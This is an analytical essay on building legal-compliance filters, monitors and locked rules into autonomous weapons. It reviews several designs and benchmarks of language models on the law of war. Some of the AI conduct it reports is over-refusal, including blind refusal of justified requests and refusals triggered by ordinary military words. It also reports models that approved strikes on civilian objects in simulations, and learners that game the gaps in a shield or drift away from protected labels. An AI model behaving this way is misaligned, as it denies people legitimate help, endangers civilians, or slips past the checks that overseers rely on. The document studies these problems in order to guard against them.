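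This search does not quite match the law. It stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, so if a large bomb passes, the software never checks a smaller missile that might have destroyed the same target and killed nobody. That falls short of the duty of precautions, because acceptable harm can still be greater than necessary. A better search would compare all the weapons likely to succeed. The estimator's measure of harm, which Arkin calls "carnage", also includes enemy and friendly casualties, which the legal test of proportionality leaves out. Unless civilian casualties are given enough weight, a position that spares five enemy soldiers could rank above one that spares a civilian.

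### The cemetery and the hospital

Arkin's group built a prototype in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. They ran a series of scenarios with a simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs, and described two of the scenarios in detail. The controller proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could prevent an unlawful strike. A fielded robot would presumably have a more restrained controller.

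In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. They are inside an area where the orders allow attacks, but they are in a cemetery, which the software lists as a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacking cultural landmarks applies, so the governor suppresses the attack. The scenario is based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

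In the other scenario, which is more like the clinic example, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and an order requires the aircraft to attack convoys. The estimator then moves the bomb's release point until the area of structural damage covers neither building, but it finds no point that also spares the taxi. Because the convoy is important enough to allow a low level of collateral damage, the governor permits the strike, and the people in the taxi may die.

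The bomb in this example has an invented radius of 500 feet for structural damage and 2,000 feet for civilian casualties. The prohibition protecting the hospital used the smaller radius. A patient walking outside the building, 600 feet from the explosion, would therefore be included in the casualty estimate but would not trigger the prohibition. The logic is sound, but somebody chose to define "attacking a hospital" as damaging the building.

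Both runs show that the parts work together. Given correct statements about the scene, the software found the relevant constraint, blocked one attack and moved another. The runs do not yield an error rate, and Arkin's group did not compare the governor with human crews or with a different filter. The same people wrote the constraints and the scenarios, so the runs could not reveal a rule that they had all forgotten.

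The larger limitation is that the simulation identified the convoy in advance, so it did not test the hardest task, which is identifying targets. Arkin states that his research assumes robots will be able to identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty reliably, which he believes will eventually be possible. Suppose instead that the munition's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for an enemy carrier, with a certainty above the threshold. If 200 civilian vehicles and two real carriers use the road during the hour, the software will, on average, mistake two civilian vehicles for carriers. The governor could approve strikes on those two vehicles and both real carriers without any fault in its logic, and half the approved strikes would be on civilians.

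### Three companion parts

The governor is one of four parts in Arkin's architecture. The others act before it, after it and before the mission starts.

One builds ethical constraints into the robot's behaviours, so that the controller proposes fewer forbidden actions. This should save time, because a controller that knows about the clinic can plan an approach around it instead of repeatedly proposing forbidden dives. But it adds less safety than having two checks might suggest. If the controller and the governor take their labels from the same perception software, a bus mislabelled as a carrier will mislead both. Outside intelligence could correct the label if the radio link is working.

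The ethical adaptor reacts after the robot has done something wrong. It uses what Arkin calls affective functions, modelled on moral emotions. For example, if a strike killed more civilians than the estimator predicted, the adaptor might tighten the conditions for the next strike. According to Arkin and colleagues, it changes the explicit list of constraints, where people can inspect the changes, and never does so during a mission. The operator must learn of any changes before the robot goes out again. A munition that destroys itself in its only attack has no next mission, so an adaptor would have to apply the changes to other munitions.

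The responsibility advisor is a program that the operator uses before launch. Arkin and colleagues designed it in answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. Their answer is to make people accept responsibility explicitly, one step at a time:

- The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, and the system checks whether they are authorised.
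- The operator picks a mission that a commander has already approved.
- The system displays each obligation to use force in plain language, with related past cases, and the operator ticks a box to accept it.
- It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, for acceptance in the same way.
- The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the constraints go to the governor.

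The people who write the constraints, and those who translate them into machine-readable form, also take on responsibility, so the brigade's choice of 100 metres can be traced to someone. But an operator who ticks a box may not have understood it, and may be unable to tell whether the map is up to date.

In a small test of the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user and planned two missions. In the cemetery mission, the advisor correctly indicated that the user had to attack enemy targets but could not attack those near cultural property. The other mission was based on video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three men laying a roadside bomb and were then told to kill the one still alive. For this mission, the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded. The test showed that the advisor could display the right rules, but not whether real operators break the law less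 often after reading them. Arkin and colleagues left that question to experiments that were still under way.

### Overriding the governor

The architecture lets people overrule the governor, either to allow fire it has forbidden or to forbid fire it has allowed. Arkin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that a leader might have to break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and bear the guilt for it. They conclude that the robot should obey the law whatever the consequences, and that only people should be able to set the law aside.

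If the governor blocks an attack, two people must send separate authorisations to override it, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system shows the operator every constraint the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator must tick off each one. It also automatically reports the override to US military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the soldiers who control it, and they are responsible for what it does. One person can stop an attack without giving an explanation.

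The design combines the governor's output and the override with a logical operation called exclusive or, which gives "fire" when exactly one of its two inputs is on:

| Governor's output | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | The weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | Off | The weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | On | The weapon cannot fire |

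This would be dangerous if built literally. Suppose the governor has approved a dive, and the operator sees children on the road and switches the override on. The governor's software then detects the children too and changes its output to "do not fire". The override is still on, so it reverses that output to "can fire". The rule requiring two people would prevent this only if the system kept track of what each override was meant to do. A separate stop signal that blocks firing regardless of the governor's output would be simpler.

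Arkin and colleagues do not recommend using the override to fire, and they say it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". The strong form of the proposal would require leaving it out.

### A switch that stays off until every check passes

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, argued that the governor would slow the weapon down when speed mattered most, because it acts on lethal responses that the robot has already generated. He also expected it to block many legitimate attacks, since no finite list of constraints could fit every situation. In his own protocol, the weapon stays off until the system has completely verified that an attack complies with the law of war, the rules of engagement, and the owner's ethics and view of the world.

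The system builds a record of one target at one moment, called a codified key. Its fields include the time, the target's position and behaviour, whether it is hostile, friendly or neutral, whether it is a combatant, and what else is nearby. Each key goes to 14 switching rules. One launches an attack that people have planned, another prevents an attack that the law forbids, and another invites a human operator to carry out an attack that is merely not forbidden. Others cover surrender, ceasefires, faults and enemy capture of the weapon.

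Arkin's design blocks an attack unless every test passes, while this one keeps the weapon off until every test passes. If the tests are the same, both designs permit exactly the same attacks, and both take time to run the tests. They can differ when the software crashes, because a weapon that is off by default stays off, while a filter that only interrupts a firing signal might let the signal through. But an engineer can also wire a governor so that the weapon needs fresh permission each time it fires, and Arkin's lethality permitter could work this way.

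A more useful difference is that Musandu wants the switch installed in missiles as well as in the aircraft that carry them. In his example, a missile is flying towards what appears to be a man planting a roadside bomb when its sensors show that the target is a toddler playing marbles, and it aborts. For the munition on the road, if a bus pulls up beside the tank, a check that continues during the dive would help fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend the attack.

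If a key triggers more than one rule, the protocol's command module declares a "key clash", cancels all the actions that have not yet happened, and waits for another key. This is cautious when one rule orders an attack and another forbids it, but dangerous when both rules require an abort. Suppose a ceasefire begins just as a missile in flight detects that its target is a child. Read literally, the protocol treats this as a clash and cancels both aborts, so the missile keeps flying. As with Arkin's override, the remedy is to give top priority to any instruction to stop.

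Musandu also wants the weapon to learn. He says that unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without labelled examples, may restrain or inspect an attack but must never start one. Yet one of his switching rules lets the weapon learn from a target's behaviour that the target is hostile and then attack. The two rules are compatible only if the second uses another kind of learning, and he does not propose a particular method. He published neither code nor tests, so the protocol is best read as a list of things a filter should handle.

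### A mission plan as a legal instrument

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which approaches the filter from contract law. The proposal covers AI agents in general, including software that makes payments or signs contracts, and has a chapter on defence. Each system is registered as a legal object that belongs to an identified legal person, such as a defence ministry. The object has smart legal instruments attached to it, which are documents in ordinary legal language in which some paragraphs have a matching rule that a program can execute. A component called the legal interlock tests every proposed act against these rules before the system carries it out.

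In a military version, the mission plan is one of these instruments. A planner drafts it in the usual format of an operation order and adds the executable rules. The officer who approves the plan thereby puts it into legal effect, and the register records that officer as the person who set its scope. For the munition on the road, the plan would contain a paragraph about the clinic with a rule beside it forbidding strikes within 100 metres. The interlock returns one of four verdicts on each proposed act:

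- **Allow**, for a dive that the plan covers.
- **Deny**, for a tank 80 metres from the clinic.
- **Escalate**, when the rules do not settle the matter or require a named person to decide.
- **Forward**, which passes the question to the system that holds the registered object's live legal status.

Escalating and forwarding both need a radio link, which the munition may not have. Blycha and colleagues therefore put some of the rules on a dedicated chip inside the vehicle, which applies them with or without a link. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone flying in mountains. The chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the plan, and when the drone regains contact, it sends back a record of what the chip allowed and blocked. An order to stop takes effect only once it arrives, but the drone's authority also expires at limits set in the plan. For the munition, these limits might be three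 o'clock or the edge of the search area.

The plan can also require two approvals for a certain type of attack, for instance from a commander and a legal officer, each through a separate interlock. If the approvals have to come during the flight, a munition behind a hill will not receive them and so will not fire. Arkin's override also requires two people, but they use it to release an attack that the software has refused.

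The interlock enforces narrower limits than Arkin's governor. It blocks attacks outside the mission plan, but Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. Software that reads the legal text may inform those judgements but not make them, and the weapon would still need a legal review. Leaving the judgements to people fits the ICRC's view that people must complete the legal assessment before activation, whereas Arkin's governor estimates harm and compares it with military necessity in flight. However, the interlock can work as designed and still allow an unlawful attack. If the officer approved a plan that didn't account for people waiting in the clinic's yard, a dive that is likely to kill them still falls within the plan.

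The architecture's records may be its more distinctive contribution. For each verdict, the interlock stores the version of the rule it applied, the time, and a digital fingerprint of the data that went in or out. After a strike on an ambulance, investigators could find out which rule allowed it and who approved that rule. They would learn less about why the camera missed the red cross, unless the plan had also required a full recording.

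Blycha and colleagues report no test of the architecture on a weapon and leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Supercomputer simulations are under way to compare the harm done by AI agents with and without the architecture, but there are no results yet. They cite tests of similar software by Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino, who placed a layer of fixed rules around four language models that answered questions for public servants in two Australian states. Across about 12,600 scored answers, the layer improved every model. Those systems gave advice in single exchanges, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino exclude highly autonomous software from their recommendations. Blycha and colleagues also say that their claims to prevent certain failures by construction still need a formal specification and an explicit model of possible attacks on the system. That model would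 have to cover an interlock that cannot reach its control system, as is normal for a munition under jamming.

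## Keeping the legal rules out of reach of machine learning

A filter applies its current rules and labels. If later training moves a threshold or changes which buildings the software recognises as clinics, the filter keeps working but enforces something that no lawyer approved. Engineers can reduce this risk by storing the legal rules where learning cannot alter them, and the law on reviewing weapons gives them a strong reason to do so.

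### When learning produces a new weapon

Legal review approves a particular system. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, which is simple enough to apply to a rifle because soldiers fire the same weapon that the state reviewed. Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, points out to defence manufacturers that this assumption fails for software. An update that changes how a system selects or engages targets can make the system legally new, as can using unchanged software in a different environment or against a different class of target. Developers continually patch and retrain such software, so it needs a series of reviews. Nobody has settled how much change requires another review.

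Some weapons would learn only during development, and others would keep learning in use. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) describes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, measures the results and adjusts its own parameters, so that training and use merge into one phase. A munition that destroys itself has little time to learn this way, but it can send back recordings, and the brigade could use them to retrain the next batch every evening. By the end of the week, the brigade would be launching munitions that run software no reviewer had examined.

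A review before deployment could in principle cover all of this, but the reviewers would have to foresee what the weapon might encounter, how each experience would change it, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. That is probably too much to ask for most learning systems, so many lawyers favour repeating the review in the field. Field reviews can still come too late. Article 36 requires states to assess a weapon's future use, and a review in June that discovers what the weapon learned in May cannot protect the people it attacked in May. Each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could reasonably learn before the next review. If the reviewers cannot be confident about that range of behaviour, they have to review sooner or restrict the learning.

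Field reviews are also hard to carry out. Thirty reusable drones that learn separately may be thirty different systems after a week, and reviewers would need access to each near the front.

Some learned changes don't need another review. A weapon might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, which serves the same goal more efficiently and adds no legal risk. But if it learns to accept shots closer to civilians than the reviewers assumed, it needs another review, even if it now destroys more tanks. A single update can make a weapon more effective and also increase the risk to civilians. A munition that learns to wait until a tank slows down will hit more often, but vehicles tend to slow down at junctions, in villages and outside clinics, where civilians are more likely to be nearby.

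According to Hua, Schuller's test for such weapons is whether they will comply with IHL to a reasonable level of predictability. The test covers only behaviour that affects compliance. A designer could therefore let the munition learn to save fuel while locking the legally critical code, provided that someone can identify that code.

### Finding the legally critical code

In the munition on the road, the legally critical code includes more than the rules:

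- the conditions themselves, with thresholds such as the 100 metres around the clinic
- the stored map, the target profile and the value of each target
- the recogniser, which turns camera images into labels such as "tank" or "ambulance"
- the program that estimates civilian harm
- the programs that work out position and time
- the program that installs updates, since it can replace all the others

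Parts that seem unrelated to law may belong on the list. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a study of opaque AI in weapons, points out that software for movement or for estimating fuel and damage can affect how the targeting functions perform. Navigation and target recognition may also share perception software. Suppose they share the early stages of image processing, and the munition's engineers fix the recogniser's final stage but let navigation keep learning. Training the munition to follow roads better would then change the data that reach that final stage. To prevent this, the engineers could give each function its own network, which adds weight and uses power, or stop navigation from learning too.

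### Freezing, separating and signing

The simplest lock is to stop all training before the legal review and field exactly what the reviewers examined. This fixes the software's parameters, but not the conditions it operates in. *Algorithmic fog of war* describes battlefields as only partly observable by a machine and as changing while it is still computing. If enemy crews weld cages onto their tanks or the ambulance service buys a different van, the frozen recogniser has to label vehicles unlike any it trained on. Software that keeps a memory of the mission may also label the same vehicle differently at different times, even though its parameters are fixed.

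Engineers can instead allow some learning but keep the rules apart from it, in memory that the learning component has no means of writing to. A digital signature then shows whether anyone else has altered them:

1. The responsible staff approve a version of the rules.
2. A program reduces the file to a short fingerprint, which would almost certainly differ if anyone changed a single character.
3. Someone who holds a secret key uses it to sign the fingerprint.
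4. When the munition starts up, it recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature against a matching public key in its read-only memory.
5. If the check fails, the warhead cannot arm.

The signature protects the file against the learning component, accidental damage and intruders who lack the key. It proves who approved the file, but not that the rules are right. If a typist entered 10 metres instead of 100 and nobody noticed, the signature would still be valid. The signature on last month's map would also still be valid, so the munition has to check a version number and reject old files. A check at start-up does not detect a change made in working memory ten minutes later, so the hardware has to keep blocking writes throughout the flight. A later section discusses who should have the authority to hold the key.

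Software updates sent by radio make this lock harder to maintain. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), by Gerald Mako, lists validating these updates among the difficulties legal reviewers face, and adds that their rapid pace makes it harder to keep auditable records current.

### A checker small enough to verify

Rules that nobody can alter are of little use if the weapon can fire without checking them. The standard solution in computer security is a reference monitor, a checker with three properties: the system cannot act without invoking it, nothing else in the system can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify completely. Arkin's governor is meant to have the first property, and the chip that Blycha and colleagues put inside a vehicle is a step towards the second.

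For the munition, a reference monitor might be a separate processor wired into the arming circuit. It would compare position and time with the stored limits and send a permission several times a second. If the permissions stopped for any reason, the warhead would disarm. The monitor's program could be a few hundred lines long, so engineers could check it far more thoroughly than a neural network with millions of parameters.

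Because the monitor must be small, it can hold only some of the rules. Rules about distances and times fit easily, but recognising a surrendering soldier takes a large learned program, whose output the monitor can read but not verify. So the rules that translate best into code are also the easiest to protect, and for the others the monitor depends on labels from software that is not locked.

"Always invoked" also needs a careful definition. Suppose the munition can send a vehicle's coordinates to an artillery battery. The monitor on the munition's own warhead would not check that message, even though the message could lead to an attack on the same vehicle.

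### Shields and backup controllers

A system trained by reinforcement learning needs more than a check at the moment of firing, because by then it may have no lawful choice left. Engineers can add a program called a shield, which they give a description of the forbidden outcome and a simplified model of how the surroundings can change. The shield computes the states from which the system can still avoid that outcome, whatever happens within the model. At each step, it blocks any action that would take the system out of those states. It can also do this during training, so the system never practises the blocked actions.

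Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brigade forbids a strike if a bus is within 40 metres of the tank, the distance the fragments can reach. The munition dives at 50 metres a second and needs two seconds to pull away, so it must break off at least 100 metres before impact. In those two seconds, a bus moving at 15 metres a second can travel 30 metres towards the tank. The shield must therefore call off the dive at the 100-metre point if a bus is within 70 metres of the tank. A filter that tests only the present situation would let the dive continue with a bus 60 metres away, and would detect the violation only after the munition could no longer pull away.

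This guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. A minibus moving faster than the model assumes, at 25 metres a second, would travel 50 metres in two seconds, so it could start 90 metres from the tank and still be within reach of the fragments. A learner may even find such errors, because if it earns a reward for every tank it destroys, trial and error will lead it towards whatever the shield permits, including dives allowed only because someone entered the wrong speed for a minibus.

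Runtime assurance uses a related arrangement. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple, verified monitor compares the aircraft's state with set limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, a switch gives control to a simple backup, which might turn the aircraft around or make it climb. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, describes this arrangement in F3269, its standard for aircraft that contain complex functions.

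Mako reports that American developers have built runtime assurance in line with the 2021 edition of that standard into software for autonomous combat aircraft. He considers it a practical way to meet the legal expectation that a weapon be predictable and controllable. One of his examples shows why the monitor should be separate from the software it watches. In April 2026, during a three-hour flight of Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft, control passed between autonomy programs from three companies. If an air force can switch programs in mid-flight, the limits have to stay in force whichever program is flying. The flight produced data on performance and compatibility, from which a reviewer could learn little about whether any of the three programs would spare an ambulance.

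The method works best where engineers can measure the limit, detect in time that the system is approaching it, and fall back on something safe. A minimum altitude meets all three conditions, since the monitor can read the altimeter and the backup can climb. A limit on "excessive" civilian harm does not meet the first condition, because no instrument measures how close an attack is to being excessive. In the last second of a dive, there may be no safe fallback. Some systems hand control back to a human operator, but the munition would need a working radio link to do this.

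### Letting the rules become stricter

A less rigid lock would let the weapon tighten a constraint by itself but never loosen one. This fits a common legal view that a weapon may learn to recognise civilians more reliably but not to relax limits that reflect the law on targeting.

Let P be the set of strikes that the reviewed system permits, and P′ the set that it permits after an adjustment. The adjustment goes in the safe direction if

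P′ ⊆ P,

which means that every strike permitted afterwards was already permitted before. For a single number this is easy to enforce. The no-strike distance may rise from 100 metres but not fall, and the permitted ratio of civilian harm to advantage may fall but not rise.

This guarantee is much harder to provide for a learned recogniser. Retraining may help it recognise ambulances at night but make it miss a few that it used to recognise by day, in which case P′ is not a subset of P. Engineers can restore the guarantee by keeping the reviewed recogniser alongside the new one and allowing a strike only if both permit it. The new recogniser can then block strikes but cannot add any. The drawback is that the weapon still will not attack lawful targets that the old recogniser mistakes for something protected.

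Arkin's ethical adaptor partly protects the legal rules, because it changes the constraints after strikes that went wrong and so tends to make them stricter. But a program with permission to add a constraint may also be able to delete one. Guaranteeing that changes never loosen the constraints would require a separate check that compares the old list with the new one and rejects any change that permits an additional strike.

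Even a perfect gate would have two drawbacks. The first is that restrictions could build up. Suppose the no-strike distance starts at 100 metres and grows by 10 metres whenever a strike does more damage than predicted. After ten such strikes the distance has doubled, and it closes more than twice as much road to strikes. The second drawback is that the enemy could speed this up by staging damage.

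Stricter rules can also lead to more harm. In the earlier example, the governor chose an approach behind the tank's hull, with 0.2 expected civilian deaths against a limit of 0.5. Suppose a new constraint rules out that approach because it passes over a school, and the next best approach has 0.4 expected civilian deaths. The governor will choose that one because it is still under the limit. The new constraint therefore reduces the number of strikes the weapon permits but doubles the expected civilian deaths from the strike it carries out.

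### How a locked rule can fail to protect the clinic

Most of these locks protect the wording of a rule better than its application. Suppose the engineers worry that their map omits tent hospitals, so they add a recogniser that scores how likely each building or tent is to be a medical unit. The locked rule forbids strikes within 100 metres of anything that scores 0.5 or more. On the day of the legal review, a tent hospital beside the road scores 0.8.

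Over the next month, the brigade retrains the recogniser on recordings from the front, where most of the tents are enemy command posts. The same hospital now scores 0.4. The rule has not changed, its signature is valid, and the checker still runs before every strike. But the munition can now dive at a tank 70 metres from a ward full of patients, because the software no longer classifies the hospital as medical.

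In symbols, let *x* be the camera image, *M* the recogniser and *R* the rule. The weapon's behaviour depends on

*R*(*M*(*x*)).

Locking *R* does not fix the result as long as *M* can change.

The drift may be systematic. If training rewards the system for destroying vehicles, the system loses some reward for every object it labels as a clinic, so training may weaken those labels. The results of a mistaken strike may not correct this, because a destroyed hospital tent can look much like a destroyed command post from the air, and a recording with the wrong label would reinforce the recogniser's error.

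To limit the drift, engineers can train the recogniser separately from any reward for hits, or allow each new version only to veto strikes. They can also test it before every launch on a fixed set of pictures. If it finds all the clinics in 200 pictures, its true miss rate for similar scenes could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test also does not measure how well it handles scenes unlike the pictures, such as a hospital under snow. Freezing the recogniser prevents the drift completely, but then it cannot learn to recognise the kinds of hospital that engineers added it to find.

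### When the law or the facts change

Permanently locking a legal rule into a weapon's software causes problems when the rule needs to change. In December 2005 a third Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions created a new protective emblem, the red crystal, for use alongside the red cross and red crescent. A weapon whose software had a permanently fixed list of emblems from a year earlier would not have recognised it.

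The facts that legal rules depend on, such as where a clinic is or whether a ceasefire has begun, change much faster than treaties. Engineers can allow for this by storing the rules permanently and loading the facts separately, as signed data with an expiry time. If a map of hospitals expires after 24 hours, the munition cannot use last month's version. But someone then has to approve a new map every day, and if a unit loses contact with headquarters, its weapons will soon be unable to fire. A later expiry time keeps the weapons usable for longer but makes them more likely to use an outdated map.

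Hua thinks weapons that learn may eventually comply with IHL better than weapons under human control, because they can process more information and find options that people overlook. She accepts Schuller's reasonable predictability as a minimum and adds a duty to maximise the probability of compliance where feasible. By her standard, a lock that kept a weapon from becoming more accurate could fall short of the duty of care towards civilians.

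Hua's main example concerns human override, but it also applies to locks. A learning weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor finds this counterintuitive and switches to target Y. As printed, Y causes fewer than ten deaths, which would make the supervisor right, so the argument presumably needs Y to cause more than ten. With that correction, Hua makes a fair point that a familiar rule can produce a worse result than an unfamiliar calculation.

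It is unclear whether a weapon could learn such calculations. Hua's model is AlphaGo Zero, which became better than any human at Go by playing against itself. It could play millions of games, each with a known result. A weapon would need an equally reliable count of the civilians it had harmed, which armies often lack even months after a strike. Until someone can supply that count, the case for letting a weapon revise its own legal limits is weak. There is a much better case for having people retrain it on verified data, followed by another review.

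### Why a language model has no separate rule to lock

The munition stores the rule about the clinic in a definite place in memory, but a language model has no such place. Billions of numerical parameters jointly produce each of its answers, and developers have no reliable way to pick out those that encode the protection of hospitals and freeze them while the rest keep learning. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) cites research which found that the internal patterns behind refusals are complex and differ between types of model.

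Developers can freeze the whole model, which preserves its mistakes along with its restraint. They can also put the rule into a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request, and sign and lock that text. But the model's parameters determine how closely it follows the instruction, so locking the text again protects the rule's wording without securing its application. Here, the same model processes the wording and applies the rule.

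This matters because language models are already used in targeting. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States used them in Iran to identify and prioritise targets. These were decision support systems, not autonomous weapons.

Where there is no coded rule to lock, developers train the model to refuse illegal actions. One proposal, Law-Following AI, would make this a general duty. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the argument of O'Keefe and colleagues that developers should design advanced AI agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal is based on the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent, such as an employee, remains bound by the law while acting for someone else. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that any such plan is difficult because many laws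 rely on human concepts, such as intent, that do not transfer easily to software. It leaves open how to make AI systems obey both the letter and the spirit of the law. Further training can also weaken a model's learned refusals.

### How well learned refusals follow IHL

Mavi and colleagues tested whether models refuse requests that openly violate IHL. They wrote 322 prompts based on the ICRC's list of 161 rules of customary law. One was a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. Eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 answered each prompt once, without follow-up, and three language models judged the answers by majority vote. These three models also recorded whether each refusal included an explanation, such as a legal reason. The researchers then repeated the test with a system prompt that listed actions forbidden under IHL and human rights law.

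| Model | Refused | Refused with an explanation | Refused with an explanation, after the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 24.53% | 98.45% |
| o3-mini | 99.07% | 7.76% | 32.30% |
| GPT-4o | 98.76% | 36.02% | 91.93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.76% | 80.12% | 91.93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.03% | 56.21% | 88.20% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.48% | 74.12% | 86.02% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.17% | 35.40% | 58.70% |
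| Mistral Large | 88.82% | 70.50% | 93.17% |

The weakest model failed to refuse 36 of the 322 prompts. The system prompt made every model give explanations more often, by about 12 to 74 percentage points. Explanations help an operator because a bare refusal doesn't show whether the model found a legal problem or merely reacted to a word. The models were less reliable when requests used technical language or asked for computer code, as requests inside a weapons system might well do.

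These prompts make the violation obvious, but real targeting requests rarely do. An officer might ask for the best way to stop a convoy without mentioning the hospital beside the road. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that refusing explicit violations may be an insufficient test because real conflicts also contain grey zones. In its simulated conflicts, every model targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent.

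Stating the rule correctly is not enough either. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. One question describes an attack that will probably cause fifteen civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without assessing whether fifteen casualties would be excessive. Some questions do not concern attacks, such as one about who must report on an officer's financial disclosure.

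Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure because their questions are lawful and a soldier may need the answer. Refusals were rare, but ordinary military words such as "engage" seemed to trigger some. Mavi and colleagues use unlawful prompts, so they count refusals as successes. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate in their study but score zero in the first, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

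The test closest to a targeting decision is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to judge the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the cases where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three models small enough to run on equipment in the field complied in 31.0 to 38.5 per cent.

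A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how lawfully it acted when it answered. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of requests and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, yet Claude had the better legal record. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was comparable. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals reflect how developers trained the models to handle sensitive subjects.

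Most violations seemed to begin when a model failed to notice that a rule applied. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also broke fewer of them, and the small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. This resembles the problem with the drifting recogniser, because a rule cannot protect a building if the system has missed its protected status. The exact scores call for some caution because the three judges were also among the nine models tested, but the gap between large and small models is too wide for that to explain.

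Li and colleagues also compressed the small models by storing each parameter with less precision, as engineers might do to fit a model into a munition. Legal compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent at the strongest compression, although nobody had retrained the models or changed their instructions. The quality of the models' tactical decisions also fell, so they may have lost general competence more than any particular restraint. Whatever the cause, a state that had approved the original model would need to review the compressed one as a new system. The compressed models were still too slow, meeting a five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios.

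Learned refusals can be too rigid as well as too weak. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, that came from an illegitimate authority, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of 14,650 such requests. Their replies discussed the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, but the models generally still did not help. Such a model might refuse to plan a route for a medic who must break a curfew to reach the wounded, even if its reply acknowledged that the medic had good reason to do so.

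Tests with isolated prompts also leave out the people who use the answers. Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluators should test the model together with its data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. An officer with that little time may accept a recommendation without noticing that the model missed a clinic.

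Developers can still lock a language model as they would other software, by freezing and signing its parameters and adding a separate checker that blocks any strike the model recommends within 100 metres of a listed clinic. But the checker has no coordinates for a tent hospital that opened this morning, so protecting that hospital depends on the model identifying it.

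## Whether a weapon can be made unable to act unlawfully

A filter that tests every strike, that nobody can alter or bypass, and whose logic is correct guarantees that the weapon carries out only the strikes its coded rules permit, given what the sensors report. The strong form of the proposal also requires that the report be true and that the rules permit nothing IHL forbids. Either requirement can fail while the other holds. If the software labels a bus as a troop carrier, the filter can permit a strike on it even though the rules are flawless. The filter can also permit a strike on soldiers whom the camera records perfectly, if they surrender with a gesture that nobody listed in the rules.

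### What a proof about the software covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tries. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for verifying the part of an autonomous system that makes choices, and applies it to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and adaptive cruise control. None of these is a weapon, but the method would work much the same way for the munition on the road.

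The systems they verify have two main parts. A control system handles continuous tasks such as steering. A program called a rational agent makes the larger choices, using stored beliefs, goals and intentions. A "belief" is a statement that the program treats as true, though it may be false. Between the two parts, another program turns measurements into true-or-false statements, as Arkin's governor does.

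Engineers verifying the munition would go through these steps:

1. They list every statement that the agent can receive from the sensors.
2. They use a program called a model checker to run the agent with every possible combination of those statements.
3. They check each run against a property, such as "never dive while believing that the aim point is within 100 metres of the clinic".
4. If a run breaks the property, they study the sequence of events that led to it and correct the program.
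5. They write down any assumptions about the surroundings as logical statements and work out what else follows from them.

Four yes-or-no statements have 16 combinations at any one moment, but about 1.1 trillion possible sequences over ten moments. A model checker saves work by skipping situations it has already examined, but the agent still has to be fairly simple. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that engineers can check either a simplified model of the system or the actual program, and that checking the program depends on being able to determine everything it can do. Checking the program is slower, but the result applies to the code that will run.

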